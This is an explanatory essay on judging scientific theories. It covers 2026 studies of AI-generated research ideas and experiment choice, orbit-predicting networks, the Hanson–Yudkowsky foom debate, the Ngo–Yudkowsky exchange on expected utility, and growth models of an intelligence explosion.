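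Testing thousands of theories with new experiments would have cost far too much, so they looked for tests that other people had already published. The system had no access to papers from July to December 2025. A second AI model worked out about five predictions from each law, searched those later papers for relevant experiments, and judged whether each result supported or contradicted the prediction. Jansen and colleagues then calculated two figures:

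precision of a prediction = supporting papers / (supporting papers + contradicting papers)

recall = laws with at least one relevant paper / all laws

A prediction that three papers support and one contradicts has a precision of 75%. Papers that don't test it have no effect on its precision, so a set of theories can have high precision even if hardly anyone has tested them. Low recall is a sign that few papers have tested the theories.

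| | Accurate theories, from memory | Accurate theories, with papers | Novel theories, from memory | Novel theories, with papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 88% | 90% | 34% | 61% |
| Recall | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
| Model's own confidence | 79% | 83% | 67% | 76% |

The accurate theories did well, but a law can achieve high precision by predicting what everyone in the field already expects. Jansen and colleagues did not check whether rival theories made the same predictions, so the 90% doesn't establish that these theories were good. The novel theories were riskier and failed more often. When the model worked from memory, only 34 of its roughly 800 novel laws had any relevant paper, so the 34% figure depends on a small and probably unusual group. The preference for publishing positive results also makes contradictory evidence harder to find, which probably raises all the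 precision figures.

Access to papers clearly helped with novel theories. Part of the benefit may have come from newer information, because the model's own knowledge ended in June 2024 and the papers went up to June 2025.

The model was much too confident about its novel theories. It gave those it generated from memory a 67% chance of being right on average, about twice the rate at which the evidence supported them. The comparison isn't exact, because the confidence figure also covers untested laws, some of which may be true. For the accurate theories, the model's confidence was close to the measured precision. Its confidence estimates were therefore less reliable for novel theories, where people would need them most.

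All these results also depend on an AI judge reading the papers correctly. Jansen and colleagues set strict rules for what counted as a test, which should have reduced errors, but AI systems can still mistake a polished account for a sound one. In Li and Chen (2026), *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, an AI judge compared 26 research ideas that their authors had carried out with untested rewrites of the same ideas. It preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and letting it search the literature did not solve the problem. Jansen and colleagues also note that when an expert reviewed the code and tried to replicate the discoveries of an earlier system, CodeScientist, only 30% passed.

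### What kind of ideas AI systems have

Several 2026 studies compared ideas from newer models with human researchers' work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers and identified a few earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine language models summaries of the earlier papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the claim that separate lines of work needed connecting, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Human researchers were much more likely to replace one faulty component of a method or to separate two mechanisms that others had treated as one.

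Ideas that connect two things are the easiest kind to produce. The models received up to eight papers at a time, and eight papers can be paired in 28 ways. Most pairs will sound reasonable because the papers share a topic, but that isn't evidence that combining them would work. When Chen and colleagues turned on extended reasoning in two of the models, the share of ideas that connected two things rose from 50% to 71% in one and from 52% to 59% in the other.

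Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature from four areas of AI research through 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models addressed many of the same problems as human researchers but seldom proposed the same solutions. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found the same pattern. The AI systems' best proposal for each paper matched 42% of the points about the research problem but only 12% of those about the method. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the forefront of their fields a year later, while human papers that built on the same earlier work covered 36.5%.

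Agreement with human researchers is a doubtful measure of quality, since the best idea could be one that nobody else had. In Zhong and colleagues' results, the model whose ideas most often matched the 2026 papers, Llama 4 Scout, got the worst reviews. They therefore asked eleven experienced reviewers to score 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals averaged 58 out of 100 for presentation, close to the papers' 63, but only 50 for expected success, compared with 71 for the papers. AI proposals that resembled no 2026 paper did worst, at 47, so the reviewers did not think the models had found good ideas that human researchers had missed.

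This comparison was a harder test for the AI systems than the one by Si and colleagues. The 2026 papers described work that people had already completed, and ideas that fail in practice rarely become papers. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the scores for expected success only reflect how plausible the proposals seemed to reviewers.

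### When checking is cheap

A source of mostly wrong ideas can still be very useful if checking them is cheap and reliable. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and a perfect check rejects all the others. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

After 3,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 95%, and the check will pick it out. The thousands of failures use up only computing time. But the attempts have to differ from one another, and they may not. When Jansen and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly, the model working from memory soon produced almost nothing but duplicates.

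Mathematics has a nearly perfect check. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct a day later, after several independent checks. Accepting the proof therefore doesn't depend on finding its argument plausible, though people still have to confirm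 that the theorem written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, which is much less work than following the proof.

However, a proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions, and a theory about the world also needs the right assumptions. A computer could have verified every step of Le Verrier's work on Mercury without revealing that Vulcan did not exist, which astronomers had to discover by searching the sky.

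The time such tests take limits how many ideas anyone can try. Carrying out 3,000 ideas at the 103 hours each that Si and colleagues' researchers needed would take about 150 years of full-time work, and far longer in fields where a single experiment lasts months. Researchers can therefore test only a few ideas, which they choose largely by plausibility. If they could recognise good ideas as well as SCORE's prediction markets recognised findings that would replicate, a favourable judgement would multiply the odds that an idea was good by 2.7, raising them from one in a thousand to about one in 370.

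Experts don't always agree about which ideas deserve a test. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, focusing on pairs where its raters agreed on the better proposal. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time.

### Choosing experiments

Much of AI research lies between these extremes, because a computer can run an experiment in hours and score the result in minutes. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes models that test their ideas by running them, then use the results to search for better ones. Several of the models' ideas turned out to match recent research papers.

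Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments in this setting. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI system wrote the code, so that programming skill would not decide the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt:

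efficiency = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026, had an average efficiency of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. Forecasters use such results to estimate how much AI could speed up AI research.

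The models also showed some ability to predict results. Jaffe and Sherburn described 1,173 experiments to them, along with earlier results from the same project, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. Guessing that the next score will equal the last one provides a simple baseline, and random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between that baseline and that limit.

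These results are strong evidence that AI models can improve a solution efficiently when the problem is fixed and they have a fast, accurate score. They are weaker evidence about research in which nobody knows how to measure success. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, one would expect a drop if the models depend on being able to check their work easily.

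The models also won without inventing anything. Another AI model examined 540 of their final solutions and found that all of them adjusted, combined or modified published methods. But the same was true of every human solution, so the tasks may not have called for invention. Handling chance was a clearer weakness. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, which makes it easier to mistake a lucky run for a better method.

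### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

An AI system can also predict results extremely well without producing a theory. In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) call such systems oracles. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately but doesn't explain how proteins fold into those shapes.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a system that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law behind them. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a neural network to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program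 that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force F depend on the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

For one sample of solar systems, the program instead found:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This formula ignores both the distance and the second mass. Four other samples each gave a different formula, equally strange. When Vafa and colleagues trained a comparison model on the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

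Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered intervals, and at the start of training the network treated neighbouring intervals as unrelated. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates directly. A network given the last 100 positions learned the size and shape of each planet's ellipse, much as Kepler had described orbits before Newton explained them, but it encoded the force only roughly.

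They then let a network see only the last two positions. For positions recorded at short, equal intervals Δt, Newton's laws imply that:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse, so the network had to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. Liu and colleagues found that it now encoded the force almost perfectly. But this was not quite a discovery of Newton's law. They gave the network only two positions because they already knew the law, and they could find the force inside the network only because they knew what to look for.

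The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately, because small errors in the positions affected it less. Anyone choosing between the networks by their predictions would therefore have picked the one without the law. That would be a sensible choice for planets subject only to the Sun's pull, as in these simulations. But Le Verrier could not have found Neptune by fitting an ellipse to Uranus's orbit, because he needed a law that also described how planets pull on each other.

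## Should new abstractions be trusted about a future unlike the past?

Le Verrier could use Newton's law to find Neptune because the new planet obeyed the same law as the planets he already knew. Anyone forecasting what very advanced AI will do has less to rely on, since the forces that shaped past progress may not shape the future. In late 2008, on their shared blog, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how to reason in that situation. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

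Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself could become far more capable than people very quickly, which he and Hanson called "foom". People had improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years while their brains barely changed. A self-improving AI would use its improvements to improve itself further, and Yudkowsky thought no past trend included a loop like that. Hanson thought a sudden explosion was unlikely, and he also objected to how Yudkowsky had reached his prediction. He wrote that almost any development can look completely new or like another example of something familiar, depending on the abstraction one chooses, so the two needed a way to decide which abstractions to trust.

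### Testing a theory where people know a lot

In a post called "Test Near, Apply Far", published on 3 December 2008, Hanson argued that people reasoning about unfamiliar things should rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar ones. He wrote that it is "easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms, accounts, theories, and abstractions", so people need to check them against cases they know well. For example, an astronomer who explains the vast voids in distant space by a new kind of matter should look for some of that matter nearby, or try to make some, before trusting the explanation.

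He also described how companies often asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted it should test the markets on many similar questions that would soon have answers. Psychologists later did this with markets on whether studies would replicate, and found that the markets tended to be too optimistic. They would have had to wait decades to learn this from a market on the year 2100.

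Hanson had already looked for a familiar case of tools that improve tools. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to help his team build better computer tools, which would help them build even better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its inventions hadn't made it extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's plan was too weak, because better software didn't change the brains of the people writing it.

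Yudkowsky himself discussed closer precedents. A compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a computer, can be run on its own code. This might make the compiler 50% faster, but doing it again gains nothing. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. Yudkowsky explained that such programs were too weak to keep finding improvements. He expected a self-improving system either to stall or to take off, because only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would let it improve at a pace people could follow. The compiler and EURISKO fit that theory, but they fit equally well with a theory in which every such system stalls.

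Yudkowsky tested Hanson's rule on a past event by asking how somebody could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions that had proved useful before humans existed. Hanson answered that it was hard to know what evidence such an observer would have had, and that some observers "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". This concedes that the rule can fail for the largest changes, but it doesn't show that untested abstractions would have done better. An observer who invented new ones could have made many different predictions about what would follow the apes, and hardly any would have included cities and spacecraft.

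The rule can also fail in the other direction. Newton's law of gravitation was as well vetted as any theory, and it still predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly.

### Three readings of Moore's law

Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He said he used concepts that he could check against history when possible, but that this was only one trick among several, because history usually fits more than one abstraction. His main example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling at a roughly steady rate. He gave three readings of it. They agree about the past, but they would differ if computers took over the research and thought 100 times as fast as people:

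| What drives the growth in computing power | What would happen to a doubling time of 18 months |
|---|---|
| The passage of time | It would stay at 18 months |
| Investment in factories and research, with diminishing returns | It would depend on how fast investment could grow |
| The amount of thinking that researchers do | It would fall to about five days |

For decades, investment grew over time and the researchers always thought at human speed. We therefore can't use chip records from that period to distinguish the three readings, just as we can't use the emeralds examined so far to distinguish "green" from "grue". But there is some argument for each of the three readings, whereas nobody seriously believes emeralds are grue.

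Yudkowsky thought the reading based on time was absurd. He asked whether history would have kept to the same timetable if the researchers had been running on the latest chips for the previous fifty years. It surely would not have. But that rules out only one reading, and the others allow anything from a modest acceleration to an enormous one. The acceleration could be modest because a chip factory takes a long time to build, however quickly its designers think.

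He found the same problem in a theory of economic growth. In one well-known model, people produce new ideas by combining old ones, three at a time. The number of possible combinations of N ideas is then:

N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

Combining 1,000 ideas in threes gives about 166 million combinations, far more than anyone can explore. In the model, progress therefore depends on the number of people exploring ideas, because the ideas won't run out. Yudkowsky pointed out that this conclusion doesn't depend on the number three. Combining the ideas in pairs gives about 500,000 possibilities, and combining them in fours gives 41 billion. If people can explore only 10,000 a year, all three versions give the same forecast for decades. A good match with the history of growth would support the claim that there are more ideas than people can explore, but not the claim about how ideas arise.

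Yudkowsky doubted even the part of growth theory that the data could support, because his friends in venture capital would laugh at the idea of an unlimited supply of really good ideas. Hanson asked whether this made growth theory useless, or no better a source of abstractions than anything someone might invent. Yudkowsky said that it might be a fine theory, but that people using it should know which parts the data had tested.

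Even when an abstraction fits the past well, it can be unclear how to apply it to the future. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's law to estimate when computers would match the human brain. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec argued at length that the trend would continue, but spent much less time on whether that much computing power would bring human-level AI. By 2008 supercomputers were more powerful than Moravec had predicted, but the AI he expected by then had not arrived.

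Yudkowsky's own evidence has the same weakness. He observed that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built in much the same way, yet humans can do vastly more. He took this as a sign that natural selection had not met diminishing returns as it improved brains. Hanson answered that a factor of four was far from enough to show that. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he proposed instead that humans became slightly better at watching and copying one another, just enough for discoveries to accumulate across generations. Both explanations fit the anatomy and the outcome. If Yudkowsky is right, a small improvement in a mind's design can have huge effects, whereas on Hanson's account most of the gains came from a great many people over a very long time.

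### How many new assumptions are too many?

Hanson defended his abstractions on the grounds that they came from fields such as growth theory, where "hundreds of researchers have worked full-time for decades" comparing ideas with data and with one another. He also thought Yudkowsky set too high a standard by talking about verifying abstractions, when Hanson had only asked people to vet them.

Yudkowsky then asked Hanson to suppose that computers had been able to run a human-equivalent researcher from 1970 onwards, and asked which vetted abstraction could predict how Moore's law would have changed. Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper, which used a simple, standard growth model to study an economy where computers do human work. He called it a crude early example of a promising approach. Yudkowsky read it and complained that its computers made labour cheaper but never thought faster than people.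 He asked why, if Hanson could add machine workers to a standard model and still call it vetted, somebody else couldn't add faster ones. "How many new assumptions, exactly, are fatal?" he asked. He wanted Hanson to state his criterion so that everyone could check that he wasn't using it only against models whose conclusions he disliked.

Hanson didn't give a number. He explained that economists' simplest models use a single quantity for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky objected that these are not interchangeable, since nine women can't have a baby in one month. He argued that scientists build on the best ideas of the previous generation, so having 100 times as many of them achieves less than giving the original number 100 times as long. He added that anyone who owned computers 100 times as fast could use them to run more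 researchers or faster ones, and would choose whichever mix worked best, so the effect should be at least as great as speeding up time by a factor of 100. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. No sharp line separates a vetted model from a new one, because each added assumption takes a familiar equation a little further from the cases that supported it, so each addition still needs its own test. Yudkowsky tested one himself when he called the difference between more workers and more time "a thoroughly vetted truth" of software management. His next step had no such support. Thinking a hundred times faster speeds up research a hundredfold only if nothing else limits it, and faster thinking doesn't shorten many experiments.

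### Hockey-stick forecasts

Later on 4 December, Hanson attacked the argument that AI progress would either stall or explode in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". Start-ups are notorious for hockey-stick sales forecasts, which start flat and then rise steeply, and he imagined a company defending one. Its founders say they have studied many models of demand for their product, and nearly all fall into two groups. Investors lose most of their million dollars in the slow group, while the company soon makes billions in the fast group. If the profit would be $2 billion, even a 0.1% chance of fast growth is worth $2 million on average, so the investment looks excellent.

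Hanson wrote that investors should still be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. Even if half of the founders' models show fast growth, that doesn't mean it has a 50% chance of happening, or even a 0.1% chance. The fraction depends on how the founders chose to describe the models and which ones they included. Similarly, the probability an astronomer gives to an unseen planet being heavy depends on whether they treat every mass or every order of magnitude as equally likely.

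Hanson also thought feedback loops were too common to be good evidence of an explosion. Larger populations have more people to invent things. Cheaper transport creates larger markets, which allow businesses to specialise, and some of them specialise in improving transport. Few such loops lead to long periods of accelerating growth. He accepted that human history as a whole shows acceleration, but described it as three sudden jumps in the growth rate.

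Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AI projects would never take off. But he pointed out that Microsoft and Google did grow explosively, so other companies' silly forecasts can't show that some law prevents explosive growth. He also thought that much of what slows a company down, such as poor incentives and regulation, wouldn't affect an AI that was a single mind. Hanson replied that he had never denied that some things explode, but that "the mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens" is weak evidence that one will. He added that people make the easiest improvements first, which should cause diminishing returns for minds as well as companies.

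Hanson's argument is a good reason to start with a low probability, though how low depends on the comparison. Start-ups are one possible comparison, and Yudkowsky preferred the arrival of human intelligence. Neither is obviously right, and a low starting probability can rise a long way if a theory passes a risky test. Yudkowsky had in fact listed some outcomes that his theory ruled out or made unlikely, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality":

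- An AI improves itself until it is as capable as a very smart person, and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that can't redesign itself up to human level and somewhat beyond, and it goes on improving smoothly without an explosion.
- Many specialised AI systems, none of them as broadly able as a person, trade knowledge and skills with one another, and the whole economy of them takes off together.

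These predictions made the theory much easier to test than the slogan "AI go FOOM", because each describes something an observer could recognise. But nobody could check the first two until AI had roughly reached human level, and if Yudkowsky was right, there would then be little time left to use the answer. The third depended on claims that people could check earlier. For example, he doubted that anyone could build an AI that did biology research as people do it but couldn't learn many other jobs.

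### What does expected utility theory predict?

By 2021, AI systems had become much more capable, mainly because companies trained larger neural networks, not because programs had rewritten themselves. In an online dialogue that year, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed what this implied. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction in 2008 and had neglected how messy such abstractions become in practice.

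Yudkowsky diagnosed the mistake differently. He compared it to a start-up that worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. Its plan for a million users might still have been sound. Similarly, he said, his argument about self-improvement could still be right about self-improving systems, although a duller route to powerful AI had come first. Ngo replied that a forecast also assumes, without saying so, that nothing else will make its central abstraction less relevant, and that the forecast is false if this assumption is. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly.

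Ngo had a current case in mind. Yudkowsky now based much of his pessimism about advanced AI on expected utility theory, which describes how to choose between actions with uncertain results. An agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

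An action with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 60, so it beats a guaranteed outcome worth 50. Agents that break the rules of expected utility theory can lose out for no benefit. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to something they prefer. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and are three pence poorer. Yudkowsky argued that an AI trained until it can solve many new kinds of problem will tend to weigh outcomes and plans in roughly this way, whatever its internal design. It would then look for ways around obstacles, much as a person who wants money looks for a way around a new regulation.

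Ngo asked which successful predictions supported the theory. He said people often overestimate how strongly existing data favour an elegant theory, and that making predictions which could fail is almost the only reliable protection against this. He thought a theory that makes such strong claims about future AI ought to tell us something new about things we can already check.

Yudkowsky answered that the theory makes plenty of correct predictions, but that they sound too obvious to impress anyone. It predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they decide what to do. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex. If evolution had nothing to do with their desires, animals might as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills, yet a sceptic will dismiss the prediction as something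 everybody already knew. He also mentioned the Apollo programme, in which brains that natural selection had shaped on the savannah got people to the Moon.

How strongly these facts support the theory depends on which rival it is compared with. They are strong evidence against the idea that creatures want things at random. Another rival theory is that people and AI systems mostly follow a large collection of habits and rules of thumb, which work well in familiar situations. That theory also implies that people want some things more than others, so this observation doesn't favor either one. The Moon landings are better evidence because they show that human planning can work far outside the conditions that shaped it. Even so, people fit the theory only roughly, as the students' mistakes about Linda the bank teller show. Yudkowsky claimed only a rough fit for AI as well, which makes his prediction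 more believable but harder to test.

One of Yudkowsky's two further replies was that we have only two major examples of general problem-solving processes, natural selection and human beings. People can reason as carefully as possible from those two, or they can profess humility while relying on another theory that they never state. Ngo thought the small number of cases made the lack of new predictions more worrying. He's right that two cases leave room for many theories, but Yudkowsky's warning applies to everyone, including people who expect advanced AI to remain a harmless tool, since they are also extrapolating from no better evidence.

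Yudkowsky also replied that people raise this objection selectively. He had seen them use the lack of advance predictions as an excuse to dismiss evolutionary psychology, and now to dismiss some dangers of AI that he considered very predictable. Ngo, however, applied the standard to evolutionary theory too. He said that the theory had produced new predictions, and that people had also misapplied evolutionary psychology in ways that are hard to detect without asking for such predictions. Yudkowsky said he held his view less firmly than he would a law of thermodynamics. He said that a person lost in a forest has to guess which way is north, but would be wrong to walk on as confidently as someone with a map.

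### Deep theories and metaphors

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that some theories are deep, in that a simple idea applies correctly to a wide range of cases its authors never considered. They disagreed about how an outsider can recognise one. Ngo later said that his main worry was that expected utility theory might be only a suggestive comparison when applied to a large neural network, rather than that it might be false. The theory is exact in simple, artificial problems, but that doesn't make it a real theory of neural networks. Similarly, economists could say that money "flows" and that markets are "turbulent", but that wouldn't make the physics of fluids a theory of the economy. Ngo wanted new predictions because they are hard to get from a comparison.

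Yudkowsky thought this confused two kinds of idea. Newton's law of gravity is a claim about the world, which people came to trust because its predictions were correct, whereas probability theory and calculus are mathematics. It would have made sense to ask Newton how he knew that the planets moved as his equations described, but odd to ask him to prove that calculus was powerful. By the same reasoning, people should ask how anyone knows that an advanced AI will resemble an ideal utility maximiser. The distinction is useful, but it helps Ngo as much as Yudkowsky, because the mathematics of expected utility isn't in dispute and the evidence has to support the claim about AI.

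One reader offered the sort of prediction Ngo had asked for. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, but doing both at once wastes energy. The reader predicted that bacteria will shut down one of the two routes, depending on which substance is plentiful. More generally, the reader expected that researchers should be able to give every substance in the cell a value, such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable substances into less valuable ones. If a cell broke this rule, the reader would look for a hidden benefit, and would count the violation heavily against the theory if there wasn't one. Le Verrier also looked for a hidden cause of Mercury's motion, but he didn't count the failed searches against his theory. The reader's prediction is a good test of whether evolution produces efficient cells, though even if it succeeded, there would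 still be a large gap between a bacterium's chemistry and an AI's goals.

Another view is that deep theories work mainly by ruling things out. A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part, because the laws of thermodynamics forbid every such machine. *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* argues that this is what Yudkowsky means by deep knowledge. It describes such knowledge as a very compact account of which hypotheses tend to turn out right. This knowledge eliminates many possibilities but seldom yields a precise forecast, so asking Yudkowsky for dates and growth rates misses its purpose.

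Yudkowsky's favourite example is Einstein, who he says found general relativity by thinking about what a law of physics should look like, and used Mercury's orbit only to check the result. In the discussion of the essay, one reader cited a correction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that Einstein had spent over a year on a wrong approach and came back partly because his calculations did not match Mercury's motion. The essay's author replied that Einstein's principles had still narrowed an enormous number of possible theories to a few. Both points seem right. The principles contributed most, but Einstein needed a measurement to see that he had gone wrong, and nobody has a comparable measurement for AI systems that don't exist yet.

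A second reader was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept telling people they couldn't understand his view until they had done the homework, but couldn't tell them what the homework was, which to an outsider amounts to "Trust me." The reader said that "science just is publishing the homework so people can poke holes in it". The essayist thought people could check Yudkowsky's ideas by studying the theories he claims to have compressed, though it would take a lot of work. That may be so, but until somebody does it, other people have little more to go on than Yudkowsky's record and reputation, and Le Verrier's record and reputation were only weak evidence that Vulcan existed.

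### Who has to prove what?

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders said that anyone who doubts that a deep theory applies to AI should name a specific way in which AI differs from the cases where the theory works. Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have also proposed grand theories that link advanced AI to capitalism, to symbolic logic and to cultural evolution. These theories are flexible enough to accommodate most counterexamples, so a listener who had to accept each one until someone refuted it would end up believing all of them. Because plausible theories are so easy to produce, Ngo seems right that whoever proposes one should supply the evidence.

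But the same rule applies to anyone who extends a trend. In the 2019 interview, Hanson preferred to estimate the arrival of human-level AI from how far researchers had got in their own specialities over the previous twenty years. He thought that people asked about AI in general trusted simple theories too much and overlooked the messy details. But he added a condition: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." He and Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 about whether the regime would change. A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue, and should give some reason to think so.

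The more each side claims, the more evidence it needs. Yudkowsky doubted that Moore's law would keep its old pace once computers did the research. To justify that doubt, he only needed to show that the pace had probably depended on human researchers, and his thought experiment did that well. To conclude that progress would explode, he also needed to know how much research speeds up when researchers think faster, how quickly improvements get harder to find, and whether anything else would slow research down. In 2008 he had no measurements of these, and he wrote that he could make only qualitative predictions.

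## How much do models of an intelligence explosion depend on what the data leave open?

By 2026 researchers had measured some of what Yudkowsky could only guess at in 2008, and several had built mathematical models of how fast AI might improve itself. Some of these models contain a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date. An older curve of this kind, for world population, reached its date on 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had published it in *Science* in 1960.

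### The population doomsday

Their formula gives the world's population N in year t:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

They fitted its three constants to 24 estimates of the population between the time of Christ and 1958, and the formula typically came within about 7% of them. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N becomes infinite. The paper gave this date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

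The formula also had a believable mechanism. Most animals compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people, who can communicate, cooperate better as their numbers rise, so a larger population grows faster. If the growth rate is proportional to population size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

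The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions:

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| July 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The last actual figure comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives the world population as 8.2 billion.

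The formula predicted total population well for three decades, and if anything its predictions were too low. Umpleby titled a 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. But the growth rate had departed from the formula long before. The formula implies that the population should have grown by 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.8% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell, mainly because birth rates declined (Faktoje, 2024). It is now 0.83%. Someone watching only the total population would have noticed the failure about 25 years later than someone watching the growth rate.

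The data also left the date open. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, fits them reasonably well too. The margin of five and a half years applied only if the formula was right.

### When research speeds up research

Models of an intelligence explosion use similar mathematics, with software in place of people. Economists often describe progress that comes from research with an equation like this:

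growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software (how much useful work it does on a given computer), R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. It is usually below 1 because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

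Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with A:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Researchers usually compare λ with β using the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

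Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, efficiency would become infinite after about seven and a half years if software had no physical limits. If β is 0.75, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the last. Progress could still jump when AI systems took over, because ten times the research effort would make it four times as fast at first, but it would then slow down.

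Past data give only a loose estimate of r. Suppose software efficiency has tripled every year. If research effort has grown 2.5-fold a year, r is 1.2, but if effort has grown fourfold, r is 0.8. Both values of r are believable, because nobody agrees on how to count research effort, and a company's staff, their skill and the computers they use for experiments have all grown at different rates.

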